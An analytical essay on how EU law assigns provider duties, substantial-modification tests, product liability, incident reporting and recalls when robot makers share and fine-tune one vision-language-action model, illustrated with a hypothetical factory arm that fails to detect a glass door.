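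None of Article 25 applies yet. It starts with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest.

### Whether Article 25 still covers machinery

On a literal reading, Article 25 does not apply to a high-risk factory arm, because machinery has moved to Section B of Annex I, where only a short list of the Act's other articles applies to high-risk systems. The coming delegated acts for machinery do not have to reflect Article 25 either.

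The limit in Article 2(2) covers only systems that are already high-risk, which leads to odd results for an arm that is not. If a factory changes the purpose of an ordinary arm so that it also ranks workers, Article 25 makes the factory the provider of a high-risk system, and the arm's first provider has to help unless it has opted out. But if an integrator makes the arm high-risk by adding a self-evolving safety system, Article 2(2) stops Article 25 from applying as soon as the arm becomes high-risk. The integrator then gets no right to learn the model's failure modes, although people's safety now depends on a learned system.

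Machinery law fills part of the gap. Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that whoever substantially modifies a machine becomes its manufacturer and must repeat the safety assessment and CE marking. Non-professional users who modify a machine for their own use are exempt. A family that fits a stronger gripper to its humanoid robot would not become a manufacturer, but a self-employed carpenter who did so for work might. The Regulation has no equivalent of the first provider's duty to cooperate.

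The Commission could fill this gap indirectly. The AI Act already requires providers to explain in their technical file how they used other firms' pre-trained models. If the delegated acts required the same file for high-risk machinery, a manufacturer would risk non-compliance by buying a model whose developer refused to describe it. Large buyers would then get the information they need, but small integrators have little power to make a large developer answer questions.

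### When a change counts as substantial

Three EU laws use the term "substantial modification", and they can give different answers for the same new weight file.

| Law | When a change is substantial |
|---|---|
| AI Act | The first conformity assessment did not foresee the change, and it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. |
| Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer did not plan the change, and it creates a hazard or increases a risk. The machine also then needs guards that alter its safety control system, or new measures for stability or strength. |
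| Product Liability Directive | The change meets the threshold in product-safety law. If there is no threshold, it must be an unforeseen change to performance, purpose or type that also alters or increases the danger. |

If new weights make a fenced robot arm swing more widely but still inside its fence, the arm needs no new guards, so the change is probably not substantial under machinery law. In a high-risk hospital robot, a similar update could be a substantial modification under the AI Act if it made the robot less accurate and the provider had not planned for this.

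Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, and that this choice determines who has to reassess later. A robot maker could declare at the start that it will replace the model's weights every month. An assessor should accept such a plan only if it includes a test that every new version must pass and a limit on what may change, such as the robot's top speed. Otherwise, the maker could install almost anything under the plan.

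### Liability for modified models

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg examine the regulatory duties that firms modifying general-purpose models have before an accident and their liability afterwards. They object to using a compute threshold alone to decide when such a firm becomes a provider, because a little fine-tuning on bad data can greatly change a model's behaviour. They would keep the threshold and add a short, structured review of who might be harmed. A firm whose changes created a major new risk would become a provider even if it had used very little computing power. Training that lets a language model move a heavy robot arm would probably create such a risk.

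Hacker and Holweg propose finding out who caused a harmful output by running the same tests on the original model and the modified one. The modifier is responsible if only the modified model fails, and the original model's developer is responsible if the original fails too. Both may be liable if the modification made the fault worse.

This comparison is practical when one VLA is built from another. Suppose the parent misses one glass door in 10,000 and a fine-tuned copy misses three. If each model were tested on 75,000 recorded scenes of such doors, an investigator would expect about 7 or 8 misses from the parent and 22 or 23 from the copy, a gap that chance would rarely produce. At an eighth of a second per scene, the test would take under three hours per model. The comparison works less well between a VLA and its backbone, because the backbone doesn't output movements. An investigator could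 ask the backbone whether it sees a door, but a correct answer wouldn't prove that the robot training caused the fault.

Hacker and Holweg also suggest a voluntary repository of original models, so that investigators have a clean copy. A new law could then presume that a developer that deposited nothing was at fault, unless it showed otherwise. Storage would not be an obstacle, since the example's 5 billion parameters take up about 10 gigabytes at two bytes each. The developer might worry more about theft, so Hacker and Holweg would also accept evidence given in confidence to a neutral third party.

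The paper argues that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act should also become a new manufacturer under product-liability law, because both laws would use the AI Act's idea of substantial modification. This conclusion fits robots badly. The paper predates the 2026 amendments, and for a factory arm the relevant product-safety threshold now comes from the Machinery Regulation. A firm could therefore be the manufacturer under both machinery and liability law without being a provider under the AI Act.

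### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after" that date, and a correction in May 2026 included the day itself. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products. However, DataGuidance notes that a substantial modification made by software update counts as a new release of the product, so such an update could bring an older robot under the new rules.

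An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Three of the directive's rules matter most for shared models:

- Software is a product, whether or not it comes inside a machine.
- The maker of a defective component is liable along with the manufacturer that built it in or allowed somebody else to.
- A manufacturer that can still send updates remains responsible for defects in its software, and for failing to send an update that safety requires.

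A component can be any item, "whether tangible or intangible", so it hardly matters whether a weight file counts as "software". Someone injured by a robot could therefore claim full compensation from either the robot's manufacturer or the model's developer, and whichever paid could try to recover a share from the other.

If a claim is plausible, a court can order the firms to disclose logs and test results, and it presumes a defect if they refuse. It can also presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Without these rules, a worker with an injured hand would have to explain the behaviour of a model with 5 billion parameters to prove a defect.

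A developer can defend itself by showing that the robot's design caused the defect, for example because the manufacturer ignored a stated condition of use and left out a glass sensor. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the fault with the knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. This argument would be weak for the glass-door fault, since the one-hour test on recorded scenes would probably have revealed it.

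Unlike the AI Act, the directive has no military exclusion, so a mechanic injured by an army supply vehicle could claim against the vehicle's manufacturer and the model's developer. The directive's definition of "manufacturer" also includes anyone who produces a product for their own use, so a factory that fine-tunes the model in its robot arms might become liable for its own version.

Liability is harder to assign when a model's weights are open. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which would cover many university models. A company that gives away weights to sell more of its chips is arguably still engaged in commerce. Where the exemption applies, the robot manufacturer has to pay for damage that the weights cause. When a manufacturer buys software from a small firm, the directive also lets the two agree that the manufacturer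 will waive its right to recover compensation from that firm. Such a deal helps start-ups, but it gives the firm best able to fix the model less financial reason to do so.

Liability has limits as a safety tool. The new Product Liability Directive covers injury, damage to non-professional property and loss of private data, but not harm such as an unfair ranking of workers. Claims for such harm depend mostly on national law, since the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The new directive could also encourage developers to give up control of their models, because a developer that can still update a model is liable for missing updates, while one that publishes the weights and has no further involvement may not be.

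### One injury in a factory

Suppose one of the example's arms goes on sale in the EU in February 2027. It has a conventional safety system, so it is not high-risk. The model fails to detect a closed glass door at the side of the work area and pushes a metal part through it. The glass cuts a worker on the other side. The light curtain was working, but the worker had not crossed it. An investigator replays the camera images through a copy of the model, which issues the same command.

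The employer must report the accident to the authorities as national law requires. The AI Act does not make the employer tell the arm's manufacturer, because that duty applies only to high-risk systems. Once the manufacturer finds out, machinery law requires it to correct, withdraw or recall arms that it believes do not comply, and to inform the authorities at once if they are dangerous. The manufacturer has no clear duty to tell the developer, and the developer has no clear duty to tell anyone else. CERRE (2025) found that the AI Act does not require providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk to share information about serious incidents with the firms that use their models, or those firms to share it with the providers.

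| Who needs the warning | What EU law requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | A medical-device maker that knows of the danger must correct its robots and warn users. | A duty to tell that maker |
| Families | A manufacturer that knows of the danger must correct its humanoids. In a recall, it must contact every buyer it can identify. | A duty to tell that manufacturer, and often the names of second-hand owners |
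| Other factories | The arm's manufacturer must correct all of its affected arms. | A duty to tell other arm makers that use the same weights |
| The army | The AI Act requires nothing. | A clause in the purchase contract |

The developer should therefore warn the manufacturers of all four fleets, since it may be the only firm that knows who they are. Each manufacturer can then use the contacts and powers it already has, though the army may still have to agree to any update.

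Cybersecurity law already works more like this. *Physical AI*, a June 2026 article by the law firm CMS that shares its title with the research survey, explains the reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours and give more detail within 72. From December 2027, they must also tell a component's maker about vulnerabilities they find in it. If a hacker had made the arm break the glass, its manufacturer would have had a day to report the weakness, but that deadline does not apply because the model made the mistake unaided. Extending the duty about components to dangerous faults in model weights would require the arm's manufacturer to report such faults to the model's developer.

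The AI Act's incident rules are slower. A provider of a high-risk system must generally report a serious incident within 15 days, or 10 if somebody has died. Suppose a bad update causes one dangerous event every 1,000 hours. If the manufacturer took the full 15 days to report it and nobody else acted, homes would have about 820 more events. The deadline is reasonable for a finished investigation, but a first warning should go out within hours.

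### Who can order an update or a recall

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, does not have sole responsibility for a fault shared by factory arms, hospital robots and home humanoids with Wi-Fi, even if one company made both the robots and the model. The amended Article 75 gives it sole supervision of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or one in the same group, made both. But the article excludes systems related to products covered by Annex I, which include these robots.

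The exclusion makes sense for mechanical safety, because the AI Office has no particular knowledge of brakes or patient hoists. But it also means that who supervises a household robot's AI can depend, oddly, on whether the robot has a radio. A robot without one falls under the Low Voltage Directive, which is not in Annex I. If its manufacturer had also developed its general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the robot's AI, but adding Wi-Fi would transfer supervision to a national authority.

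In the example, each civilian fleet has its own national supervisors, who can order a manufacturer to correct or recall dangerous robots. They can't order the developer to repair the weights for everyone, because the weights are not a robot arm or a medical device. The Commission can restrict a general-purpose model, but that power may cover only the backbone, which might be working as intended. A coordinated recall would therefore require either separate orders to several manufacturers or a developer willing to act.

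An EU rule could require the authority that receives the first report to send the weight file's fingerprint to the other authorities. It could also appoint one authority to deal with the developer, while each still made the final decision on the robots it regulates. This would be easier than creating a new robot agency, and it would preserve the medical and machinery expertise that a single supervisor might lack.

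### Checking that an update is safe

A quick update is only useful if it doesn't cause a new problem. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm. A routine update makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The unchanged alarm system then performs worse because its settings were based on the old estimates.

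The manufacturer or integrator should approve each update to the model's weights for its own robots, because an update can make existing safeguards inadequate. Suppose new weights help a robot recognise glass doors but also raise its hand speed from 0.6 to 0.9 metres a second. If the robot takes half a second to stop, its hand now travels 45 centimetres instead of 30, and a sensor placed for the old speed may be too close. The developer could test the weights thoroughly and still miss this, since it doesn't know where the sensor is.

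*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes tests for this kind of problem. It measures how often a robot still works properly after an upgrade, whether longer chains of tasks still work, how often engineers need to restore the previous version, how fast a person can take control, and how complete the records are. These measures are more useful to an inspector than another average success rate. But the benchmark is designed for robots whose capabilities can be upgraded separately, and a VLA stores most of its skills in one set of weights. An engineer can't update only the door-opening skill, so a change meant for doors might affect how the robot carries a knife.

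Developers can also catch bad updates by releasing them in stages. If the developer in the example first sent new weights to 200 home robots, those robots would together run for about 550 hours a day. A fault that caused one dangerous event every 1,000 hours would very probably appear within five or six days, when about three events would be expected. Releasing the update to all 20,000 home robots would cause about 300 events in the same period. Staged release does not catch rare faults, because one that appears once in a million hours could take 15 years to show up in the small group.

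### How much to place upstream

The case for placing most duties on the developer is that one firm can do work that many others would otherwise have to repeat. Lawyers call the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost the "least-cost avoider". Hacker and Holweg use this idea to argue that even a model that only writes code should count as general-purpose, because code affects almost every industry. By the same reasoning, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that only outputs movements would count too. The least-cost avoider idea also applies to repairs, since a manufacturer that finds a fault in the weights may lack both the training data and the computing power to correct it.

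The case for placing duties downstream is that most of what makes a robot dangerous is outside the model. The developer doesn't know that a kitchen has a toddler in it or that a nurse has bypassed the emergency stop. In work on information sharing, Schnurr also raises the concern that costly high-risk duties could spread to every supplier of an ordinary part. Suppose hospital-grade obligations cost the example's developer $500,000 a year, or $2,500 for each of its 200 hospital robots. The developer might stop supplying hospitals, which make up under 1% of its fleet, and patients would lose the chance of a safer lift.

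That is a good argument against making the developer answer for every hospital, but it doesn't rule out requiring the developer to test its weights and warn its customers. Those duties take about the same work however many kinds of robot use the model, and the developer can do them without knowing anything about hoists. The manufacturer or operator should still assess each ward or kitchen, because the developer would have to start again for each one.

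Responsibility should also shift as customers modify the model. A factory running the original weights depends almost entirely on the developer to find and repair faults. After several rounds of fine-tuning, the fine-tuner may understand the modified copy better than the developer does, and a correction to the original model may no longer work in the copy. Contracts should therefore name the version at which responsibility for repairs passes to the fine-tuner, and the developer should still have to warn the fine-tuner about faults in the original.
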